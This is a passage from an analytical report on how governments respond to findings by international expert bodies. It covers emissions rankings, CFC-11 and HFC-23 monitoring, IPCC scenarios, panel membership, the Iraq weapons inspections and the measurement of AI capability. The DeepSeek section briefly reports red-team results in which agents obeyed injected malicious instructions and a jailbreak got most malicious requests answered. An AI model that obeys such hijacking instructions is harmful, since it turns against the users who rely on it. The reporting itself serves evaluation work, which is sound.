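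Other specialists found fault with both sides. Harold Brookfield of the Australian National University accepted that the burden of cutting emissions fell mainly on the North, but he thought population had nothing to do with how nature absorbs carbon. He was also surprised that Agarwal and Narain had accepted the institute's very uncertain estimate of the carbon released by deforestation. Daniel Théry, of a French research centre, wanted the institute to drop its index. He pointed out that it could not work for 1968 or for 1974 to 1978, when methane in the atmosphere fell and there was no increase to share out. Zhao Songqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought the charge of "environmental colonialism" too strong. *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions* (Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra, 1992), by a second Indian team, also re-examined the institute's numbers. Its lead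 author, Pachauri, later chaired the IPCC.

A book from the United Nations University shows how much the choice of index matters even when nobody disputes the data. In 1986 the United States emitted 8.3 times as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement as India. Per head the ratio was 27, and per head with past emissions included it was 55. Counting methane as well lowered the ratio to 2.9 if the effects are added up over 20 years and to 5.7 over 500 years. The book also notes that most of the roughly two dozen countries with national targets had set them for carbon dioxide from energy. The institute's wider count, which included forests, rice fields and cattle, made poor countries look more responsible than the measure governments were then using for themselves.

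The climate convention that governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 used neither ranking. Its drafters listed the developed countries that had special duties in annexes, and noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past emissions. Governments now report their own emissions, using methods that the IPCC developed. This ended the institute's role as the main source of such figures in the negotiations. Many other pressures shaped the convention, and the quarrel over the index may have had little effect on it.

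### A banned gas over eastern Asia

CFC-11 is an ozone-depleting gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol ended production for ordinary uses worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his co-authors reported in the journal *Nature* that someone was apparently making it again.

Montzka and his co-authors estimated emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in the air. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, at about 2 per cent of the total a year. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, it should lose about 100,000 tonnes a year when nobody emits any. If it loses only 40,000, then 60,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected, but they should have been falling. Instead, the decline in concentrations slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka and his co-authors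 calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, while governments were reporting almost no production. They warned that changes in air circulation in the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent rise. Differences between the two hemispheres, and other pollutants that reached Hawaii together with the CFC-11, suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

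That was too vague to hold any government to account. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his co-authors published a finer estimate, also in *Nature*. They used stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record a spike when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. The researchers used wind models to trace the spikes to their likely origin. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough.

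China had begun to respond before Rigby's paper appeared. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018) reported that the parties spent much of their July 2018 working group meeting on what to do about the emissions. That month the Environmental Investigation Agency said that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. China's inspectors visited more than 1,100 firms that year and reported illegal use at about ten. So few firms could hardly account for thousands of tonnes of emissions a year unless some were very large. The parties' decisions on CFC-11 in 2018 and 2019 did not name China.

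In 2021 Montzka and his co-authors reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. A companion paper, led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea, found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level. Chinese enforcement is the most likely reason for the decline, although the measurements cannot show whether a factory stopped because police raided it or because its owner feared a raid.

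The American and Asian measurements came from separate instruments, which made the finding hard to dismiss as one laboratory's mistake. But the teams overlapped, since Rigby was a co-author of Montzka's 2018 paper. The separate instruments would therefore have done less to reassure anyone who suspected the researchers of a shared bias.

### HFC-23 and the search for new stations

The same stations have detected another gap, which has lasted much longer. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. Based on the measures China and India reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes a year. Kieran Stanley and his co-authors calculated in *Nature Communications* in 2020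 that emissions had instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

Emissions have since fallen but remain well above what governments report, according to EIA. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) described the gap as one of the more contentious items at the parties' meeting in Nairobi that month. The parties asked their scientific and technology panels for more analysis, and a UNEP Ozone Secretariat paper for the next meeting includes a request that the panels take account of how governments estimate HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production. This is sensible, because a factory that estimates its emissions from an assumed rate of destruction will report low emissions even when its incinerator is out of order. A year later, in Kigali, KT Press still listed the gap among the concerns about the amendment.

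The parties lack the monitoring to track down most such gaps. In July 2026 the technology panel's fire suppression committee presented a map of places where halon might be escaping, and delegates from the EU, Cameroon and the United States asked why it covered only Europe. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the committee answered that it had used the available data and that better regional monitoring would allow it to pinpoint sources. The patchy coverage is also unfair, because monitoring is likely to detect an illegal factory upwind of Jeju eventually but may never detect one in a region without a station.

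An advisory committee has identified ten possible locations for stations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have said they are interested in hosting stations. The Multilateral Fund opened a funding window for pilot projects in June 2026, and the EU was trying to raise 4.5 million euros for at least three stations. The committee's requirements include buildings, staff, a common measurement standard and data sharing.

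Host governments want limits on what the stations are for. In July, India and Saudi Arabia insisted that hosting was voluntary and that the stations would not police or enforce anything. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would have to agree to it. In the CFC-11 case, such a rule could have given China a veto over the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. China is building a large station and calibration facility of its own, which will let it check foreign measurements of its emissions. Other countries will have more reason to believe China's own figures if it shares the raw readings.

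### Poor regions in the IPCC's scenarios

For its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC collected well over a thousand scenarios, which are model calculations of how the world's economy, energy use and emissions might develop. Such scenarios come from a small number of large models, most of them maintained by teams in Europe, the United States and Japan. Teams in Brazil, China and India also build models but contribute far fewer results. Because the IPCC does not run models itself, even a chapter team with perfect geographic balance would have had to assess the same scenarios.

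Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, three researchers in India, objected to the scenarios' assumptions and concluded that the models reach their climate goals partly by keeping poor regions poor. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, first released in 2022, examined 556 of the 700 scenarios that hold warming to about 2 degrees or less. In 2050, income per head stayed below the world average in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of developing Asia, where about 60 per cent of the world's people would live. Energy use per head also remained unequal.

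The finding that some regions fall below the average proves little by itself, since this must be true unless all regions are equal. Stronger evidence comes from which regions these are and how slowly the gaps close over three decades. The gaps come partly from the inputs, because modellers usually take population and economic growth from a shared set of projections instead of calculating them. They also come partly from the instruction to cut emissions wherever it is cheapest. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $20 in India and $60 in Germany, the model makes the cut in India first.

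Modellers reply that this instruction concerns where cuts happen and leaves open who pays for them. Germany could pay for a cut in India, and both countries could be better off than if Germany had made a more expensive cut at home. Shonali Pachauri of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria and colleagues, including prominent modellers, took this approach in *Science* in 2022. They started from the investment that scenarios call for in each region and estimated how much of it richer regions should finance under different principles of fairness. The IPCC had also warned that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. That warning appeared in its own summary, which governments approved line by line in April 2022, before the Indian critique came out.

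The reply answers the complaint about cost well, but it answers the complaint about growth less well. A scenario that allots little energy to Africa in 2050 describes a continent with fewer factories and air conditioners, whoever pays for its solar panels. It could mislead a reader who uses it to judge how much gas or steel an African country will need. Scenarios are explorations, not forecasts, as modellers can point out, but ministries and banks often use them as forecasts.

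The dispute is unresolved, and the IPCC has not withdrawn the scenarios. To change the results, critics would need alternative growth projections and teams able to run them, which takes years of salaries and training. A few more authors from the regions concerned could make the chapter's caveats clearer, but they could draw only on scenarios that already exist.

### What made findings easier to accept

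The cases differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but they show which remedies were present when a finding led to action.

| Case | Could outsiders get the data? | Who checked it? | Had governments agreed the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions ranking, 1990 | In part | Critics in India, and commentators elsewhere | No | Climate convention used neither ranking |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Two measurement networks, with some shared authors | Yes, no production for ordinary uses | Emissions fell within about two years of the first paper |
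| HFC-23 | Yes | Several research groups and the treaty's panels | Yes, but only "as far as practicable" | Gap smaller, still open after more than five years |
| IPCC scenarios | Yes, in a public database | Critics in India | No | No agreement |

Open data mainly helped the critics. Agarwal and Narain could redo the institute's ranking because it had published its country figures, and Kanitkar and her co-authors could examine hundreds of scenarios because the IPCC's collection was public. Openness did not produce agreement in either case, but it made the disagreement more precise because both sides could point to the assumption in dispute. Publishing results without the method would have been much less useful. Jodha complained in 1992 that scientists in the South often lacked access to data and methods that their northern colleagues had.

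A second team is most valuable when it uses different instruments or assumptions. NOAA's readings and those from the Asian stations could have contradicted each other, so their agreement made both more credible. A second group running the same climate model with the same growth projections would add little.

Stations in the region made the CFC-11 finding persuasive because their data allowed scientists to turn a global anomaly into an estimate for particular provinces. They also gave South Korean and Japanese scientists a share in the discovery. This may not have made the finding more acceptable in Beijing, which might trust a neighbour's data no more than an American agency's. Good regional data also cannot fully explain what happened with CFC-11, because the HFC-23 case involves the same stations and much the same countries, yet the gap between reported emissions and atmospheric estimates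 has persisted.

The rule may matter more than the data. China had already accepted a ban on CFC-11, so once the measurements held up, little was left to dispute. Small foam makers were also easier to shut down than the large chemical plants that produce HFC-23, and press coverage in 2018 embarrassed the government. Any of these factors could have been decisive, and one success is not enough to show which one was. With the emissions ranking, by contrast, the parties would have argued about population and sinks even if the data had been perfect.

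A body that has to classify states can reduce this confusion by publishing its measurements before anyone applies a rule to them, then showing how the classification changes under each rule that governments are considering. The United Nations University's ratios for the United States and India, which ranged from 8.3 to 55 using the same emissions records, are a good example. Governments would still disagree over which ratio to use, but a state that disliked its classification would have to say whether it was disputing the measurements or the rule. Independent measurements of AI capability are harder to obtain, because outsiders cannot test a company's models from a distance the way a monitoring station can sample air downwind of a source.

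## Does balanced membership make states trust the findings?

According to *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes* (Lahsen 2002), the IPCC's leaders assume that a country's leaders are unlikely to accept an assessment unless scientists from that country helped to write it. This is partly why the panel's reports stress how many scientists took part and how many countries they came from.

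The claim that balanced membership makes states trust the findings is hard to test. A direct test would give governments the same finding from differently composed panels and record which governments accepted it, but no ministry would take part while its own interests were at stake. The evidence comes from interviews in India and Brazil, assessments designed to be inclusive, survey experiments, and the case of Iraq, where the Security Council replaced one inspection commission with another that recruited its staff differently.

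### Interviews in India and Brazil

In the mid-1990s, fewer than a hundred people in India worked continuously on climate change. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, described how these researchers worked and what they thought of the IPCC. The IPCC's 1995 volume on physical science had three Indian authors and 158 American ones. The research also appeared as a journal article based on detailed interviews, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India* (1999). The 1997 paper does not give the number of people interviewed, so readers cannot tell how common each opinion was.

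Most of the researchers were acutely aware that international assessments were political. They objected to unequal influence over the agenda, unequal funding and difficulty getting their ideas accepted, and some worried that taking part would endorse an unfair process as a global consensus. Some of the Indians who had served on the IPCC felt that they had at least raised their concerns there, but others thought that contributions from poorer countries hardly shaped the reports. One well-known researcher said of the choice of authors that "everybody invites their friends".

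Having compatriots on the panel helped a little, at least in the eyes of those compatriots. Kandlikar and Sagar doubted that a few people could represent a country as diverse as India, whatever their intentions, and thought it mattered more whether members were in active discussion with others at home. India had few channels for that. One official in the environment ministry handled all IPCC business along with other work, and the ministry sometimes failed to contact Indian experts when the panel sought authors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of scientists' views than of the government's, since climate change was a low priority for most ministries and officials with no time to read a report have no reason to trust or distrust it.

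One dispute was over the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1990 estimate that India's rice paddies released 37.8 million tonnes of methane a year, out of about 100 million from paddies worldwide. The agency had applied emission rates from European and North American studies to Indian fields. The figure mattered because governments were about to negotiate a climate convention, and many people in developing countries thought it unfair to treat methane from subsistence farming like carbon dioxide from cars.

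In 1991, close to 50 Indian researchers from 16 laboratories responded by taking measurements at 17 sites. They estimated India's emissions at about 4 million tonnes, roughly a ninth of the American figure. An Indian member of an expert panel could have questioned the borrowed emission rates, but only measurements from Indian fields could replace them. Foreign researchers largely ignored the result. One reason may be that many Indian scientists published in Indian journals, because their colleagues could not afford the international ones. Later estimates for the world's paddies fell to about 60 million tonnes, still well above what the Indian work implied.

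The political scientist Frank Biermann also studied India. His *Big Science, Small Impacts* (1999) treated expert networks such as the IPCC as institutions that supply governments with information, and examined how far they influenced Indian policy-making. Influence is easier to observe than trust, but a ministry can ignore a report it trusts if the report is irrelevant to its decisions.

In preliminary work, Lahsen studied Brazilian scientists, science administrators and government officials who dealt with climate change. She found that the same people could view the subject sometimes as members of an international scientific network and sometimes through Brazil's history and memories of colonialism. Having a Brazilian on a panel therefore does not guarantee that people in Brazil will trust its findings. An official in Brasília may see a compatriot with an American doctorate as representing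 Brazil's views at the IPCC or as bringing the IPCC's views home.

In later work Lahsen argued that participation is a limited remedy unless people also address the inequality and mistrust behind the demand for it. Subsequent events in Brazil partly support her. A group of scientists set up a national panel modelled on the IPCC, and a key climate policymaker tried to gather well-known Brazilian scientists to write replies to IPCC drafts that conflicted with national interests. Brazilians were already serving as IPCC authors by then, but this had apparently not satisfied the policymaker.

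### Assessments with wide participation

The Global Biodiversity Assessment had more than a thousand authors and reviewers, but the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy*, found that some countries, particularly in the developing world, viewed it with hostility. One of its scientists said it "sank like a lead balloon". The parties had not commissioned the assessment, and the wide participation of scientists did not make up for that.

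Organisers of a later assessment, on agricultural science and technology, tried to avoid such problems. It ran from 2003 to 2008 and involved over 400 scientists. In *Global Engagements with Global Assessments*, Scoones describes it as a response to criticism that earlier assessments were top-down and dominated by Northern experts. It aimed to be more inclusive in design and process, and representatives of companies and campaign groups joined governments in overseeing it.

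Nearly 60 governments approved the assessment, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse it. Large agricultural biotechnology companies had already withdrawn, complaining about its treatment of genetically modified crops, which the reports did not present as a main answer to hunger. These countries and companies had a great deal to lose if others adopted that view. The wider membership may still have helped by winning support from governments that would have ignored a Northern report. But it did not produce general acceptance, and the complaints about imbalance now came from rich countries.

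### Survey experiments

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment on members of the public in four countries in different parts of the world. The experiment covered organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate. The researchers randomly assigned respondents different descriptions of an organisation, so they could attribute differences in the answers to the descriptions.

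A survey study of organisations' legitimacy separated procedure from performance and distinguished democratic, technocratic and fair qualities within each. On an expert body, a rule giving every region a say would be a democratic quality of procedure, and choosing members for their knowledge would be a technocratic one. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate respondents considered the organisations, which is some evidence that the public doesn't care only about results.

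Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, an account of an experiment, reports that institutional qualities mattered for the Security Council and the International Monetary Fund but not for the UN's climate body. The researchers thought that existing beliefs and cultural disputes probably determined people's attitudes to climate organisations. If so, a better-balanced panel may change few minds on a subject where people have already taken sides.

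Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, point out that most of this research has also left out an organisation's power and purpose. They studied both with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge organisations that differ in several features at once. Power is particularly relevant to panels that classify states, because people may demand a greater say in a body that can change their country's obligations than in one that only writes reports.

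None of these experiments varied the membership of an expert panel. An American experiment did vary a committee's membership, though by gender instead of nationality. For *All Male Panels?* (2019), Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo described a hypothetical state legislative committee to a representative sample of Americans, varying its share of women and its decision. Respondents considered the process more legitimate when women held half the seats. Equal numbers also made a decision against women's interests more acceptable. This is the most direct evidence that balanced membership can help people accept a finding they dislike, though the respondents had nothing at stake in the hypothetical decision.

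A survey respondent can call an organisation legitimate without consequence, but a ministry that accepts a finding may have to close factories or explain a larger bill to parliament. A government also knows more about the organisation and has officials whose job is to look for reasons to object. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, came closer to such decision-makers by surveying 860 elites from several countries and sectors between 2017 and 2019. Those who were more satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation was tended to consider it more legitimate. The survey was not an experiment, so people who already liked an organisation may have rated everything about it more highly.

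Governments also influence what the public thinks. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) tested how messages about five organisations affected almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If a government tells its citizens that foreigners control a panel, publishing a balanced membership list may do little to persuade them otherwise.

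### Two inspection commissions in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. The commission's board of about 20 members included people from the Soviet Union, China and several developing countries. But the board's nationalities did not reflect those of the staff who did the daily work. Governments lent and paid most of these staff, and many came from the United States, the United Kingdom and other Western countries that could spare weapons specialists.

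The commission's technical record was strong. Its teams supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. They also questioned Iraq about unexplained imports of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. It expelled the Americans among them in late 1997, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, an American, saying it had too many Americans and Britons. The charge of spying had substance. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had for three years hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge. The inspectors had withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq, and Iraq refused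 to let them back.

In December 1999 the Council replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under Resolution 1284, its staff came from "the broadest possible geographical base" and were international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments. The UN paid the staff from Iraq's oil revenues. Russia, China and France opposed the Secretary-General's first choice to lead UNMOVIC, Rolf Ekéus, who had run the old commission for six years, and the Council settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but said he would give none in return.

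Iraq was not much more willing to accept the new commission. It kept the inspectors out for almost three years and admitted them in November 2002 under threat of war. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused them, too, of intelligence work. By February the operation had more than 250 people from about 60 countries in Iraq, including about 100 of the commission's own inspectors.

In less than four months the commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he reported that his teams had found no banned weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

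France, Germany, Russia and China concluded that the inspections were working and should continue. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain pointed to the questions Iraq had not answered and argued that it had wasted its last chance. Both sides could quote Blix, and they disagreed mainly about whether Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed or the inspectors had to find weapons. Changing the inspectors' nationalities would not have settled that. US Vice-President Dick Cheney also rejected the nuclear finding, saying on television that ElBaradei was wrong. After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not had stockpiles of banned weapons.

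The new recruitment rules may not be why France, Russia and China relied on the second commission's reports. In 1998, when the old commission's findings were used to justify the bombing, Russia and China condemned it and France declined to support it. The United States relied on the inspectors' findings in 1998 and set them aside in 2003. Both times, each government's use of the reports matched its position on the use of force, although the staffing had changed in between.

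The new rules had a narrower benefit. Iraq repeated its accusation of spying, but no evidence like Gellman's emerged that a government had used the new commission as cover. Governments that wanted more inspections could therefore cite its reports without defending it against a proven case of spying.

### Compatriots, checking, past record and cost

Having compatriots on a panel is not enough to make a state trust its findings. The United States was not among the first to accept the findings of 2003, although Americans worked for the commission and one had a seat on its advisory college. The sharpest critic of the Montreal panel's funding estimate was also the government with the most members on the panel. But the Indian researchers clearly resented having so few colleagues on the IPCC, and Iraq could point to the nationality of Ritter's team. Leaving a region out can harm a panel more than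 including it helps, because exclusion gives a government an easy complaint, while a seat does not commit it to agreeing with the result.

A government that can check an expert body's findings may have less need for a seat on it. China faced CFC-11 readings from two measurement networks, and India could answer the American methane figure because it had its own laboratories. Checking does not always end a dispute. The Indian measurements widened the disagreement, and foreign researchers did not take it up. Checking is also expensive. India's climate research programme had about $2.5 million for the five years from 1997, while the US programme on global change had $1.7 billion a year. Kandlikar and Sagar met a leading monsoon modeller and IPCC lead author who had spent five years trying to obtain a $10,000 computer. India was one of the better-equipped developing countries, and most others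 could check far less.

A good record could reassure governments that cannot check the findings themselves, but they can choose which part of the record to consider. The IAEA had failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War, and Cheney cited its earlier underestimates when he dismissed ElBaradei's finding. He could also have cited the agency's success in finding and dismantling much of the programme after 1991. Confirmation can also come too late to affect a decision. The American-led search confirmed the inspectors' main finding more than a year after the invasion.

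Cost explains governments' responses to findings in more cases than any other factor. Donors disputed the Montreal panel's estimate because they would have to pay, and Bangladesh welcomed an assessment that gave it more time. On Iraq, governments gave the most weight to the reports, or parts of reports, that suited their policy. China's enforcement against CFC-11 is only a partial exception, because it was cheap for a country of its size. These studies contain few, if any, cases of a government accepting a finding that was expensive to act on mainly because it approved of the panel's members.

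Governments with little at stake in a finding have less reason to accept or reject it out of self-interest. In early 2003, six elected members of the Security Council were uncommitted on a resolution that would have cleared the way for war with Iraq: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. None planned to invade, and most had few means of checking either side's claims about Iraq's weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom lobbied them hard but could not get the nine votes they needed and withdrew the draft on 17 March. Independent inspectors with no record of spying probably mattered more to these governments than to Washington or Baghdad. But the six also had to consider public opinion at home, their neighbours and the aid or trade they might lose, so their reluctance does not show how much the inspectors' reports influenced them.

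## Who measures AI capability, and how other states have responded

A panel that sorted states into AI capability tiers would need to know how much computing power each state has, how many advanced models its companies have trained and what the best of those models can do. A few organisations produce most of these figures, and the most widely used are American. In 2026 the UN appointed an AI panel with members from 37 countries, but the main statistics in its first report came from the United States.

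### Who produces the measurements

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the new UN body, found that AI developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release, and no one outside the companies checks those thresholds against a common standard.

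The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. The UN panel relied on this kind of measurement when it wrote that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

Other states often cite two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both test American models under voluntary agreements with the developers, sometimes before release. They need a company's consent to examine a closed model in depth, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work).

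China has its own evaluators. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and tests them for dangerous capabilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety tests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes comparisons of Chinese, American and European models.

| Producer | Country | Who pays | Access to models |
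|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Mainly United States and China | Investors and customers | Full access to their own |
| METR | United States | Donors; it takes no fees from developers for evaluations | What companies choose to grant |
| CAISI | United States | Federal government | Voluntary agreements, and any model with public weights |
| UK AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | British government | Voluntary agreements, and any model with public weights |
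| Epoch AI | United States | Grants and commissions, including one from OpenAI | Public services and published information |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Mainly the state | Its own models, public weights, and limited access to closed American models |

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, mostly compiles data on test scores, model releases and data centres. The UN panel's evidence on capability depends heavily on Epoch. The panel's chart of rising scores, taken from Epoch's database, covers three tests. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95, and on FrontierMath it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. American groups built all three tests, although about 1,000 people in some 50 countries contributed questions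 to Humanity's Last Exam.

The panel reported that 59 notable models released in 2025 came from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. It took these figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which has relied on Epoch's data for such counts in recent editions. It took each country's share of computing power from a study by researchers connected with Epoch. The panel's forty experts, who came from five regions, therefore relied on one small American institute for much of what they wrote about who leads in AI.

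Epoch's figures may well be right, but they are less certain than they look, because the computing study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Of the capacity it found, 75 per cent was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. If it found only half as large a fraction of China's capacity as of everyone else's, China's real share would be about 26 per cent and the American share about 65 per cent. The body of the UN report describes the clusters as the 500 "largest-known", but the executive summary calls them the world's top 500. *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper The National, also uses the shorter wording. A treaty threshold based on computing power would need to specify that the figures cover only known clusters.

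OpenAI paid for most of the original FrontierMath problems and had access to them, and Epoch did not make this clear to the mathematicians who wrote the problems until late in the project. Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI to check its results. A state that distrusted American companies could still reasonably ask why the UN was using a test that one of them had commissioned.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

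In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and whose weights anyone could download. That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek at the end of September.

CAISI's evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some unreleased ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the smaller OpenAI models performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average.

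The gaps in security were much wider. CAISI gave agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as agents on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated what CAISI considered inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

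Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied that the government had turned open science into a security scare. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden code or theft of data in DeepSeek's weights, and that users could run the model on their own computers and add safeguards.

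In a paper in *Nature* that same month, DeepSeek's researchers had already rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and said that open models were easier to jailbreak because people who run them locally lack the filters a company puts around its own service. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania had found in January that R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts, but Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, failed on 96 per cent of them in the same test. DeepSeek would therefore have looked ordinary next to Llama, rather than unusually unsafe as it did next to the American models CAISI chose. Those included an open model from OpenAI, so open weights alone cannot explain the gap.

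Other laboratories could repeat the public benchmarks to check the results, but not the private tests. For the count of Communist Party narratives, an agency of a rival government decided which statements were misleading. Lutnick's announcement did not distinguish between these levels of evidence.

CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because their weights were public. A Chinese institute cannot examine OpenAI's best models this way, because OpenAI keeps their weights private and does not offer its service in China. As long as Chinese companies publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly do not, American evaluators will be able to examine the inside of Chinese models more easily than Chinese evaluators can examine American ones.

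### How the UN chose its AI panel

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, an open call from 25 September to 31 October drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people.

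The selection criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. The Secretary-General also had to give due consideration to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's 19 women and 21 men serve for three years in a personal capacity.

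Governments had disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and a loose role in guiding the panel's administration, while Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies.

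As with the Committee for Development Policy, the Secretary-General submits one name for each seat on the panel. The Assembly normally approves such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but the reasons she gave were about the UN's role. She called the panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also opposed any attempt to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The UN summary of the debate records no American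 complaint about the members' nationality or competence. The United States had two members on the panel, the most any country could have.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote was held and repeated the group's call for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China separately asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. The United Kingdom said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence, rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives, and asked its members to agree on how to handle evidence and disagreements.

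Ukraine joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to state institutions. He is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

### Where the 40 members work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a country and a short biography for each person. The table's workplace column is based on the location of each member's main post. Where the biography does not make this clear, as with the members from Cabo Verde, Mexico and Pakistan and one of the two from China, the table counts the member in the region of their nationality. It does the same for Maria Ressa, who co-founded a news organisation in the Philippines and also teaches at Columbia University in New York.

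| UN regional group | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
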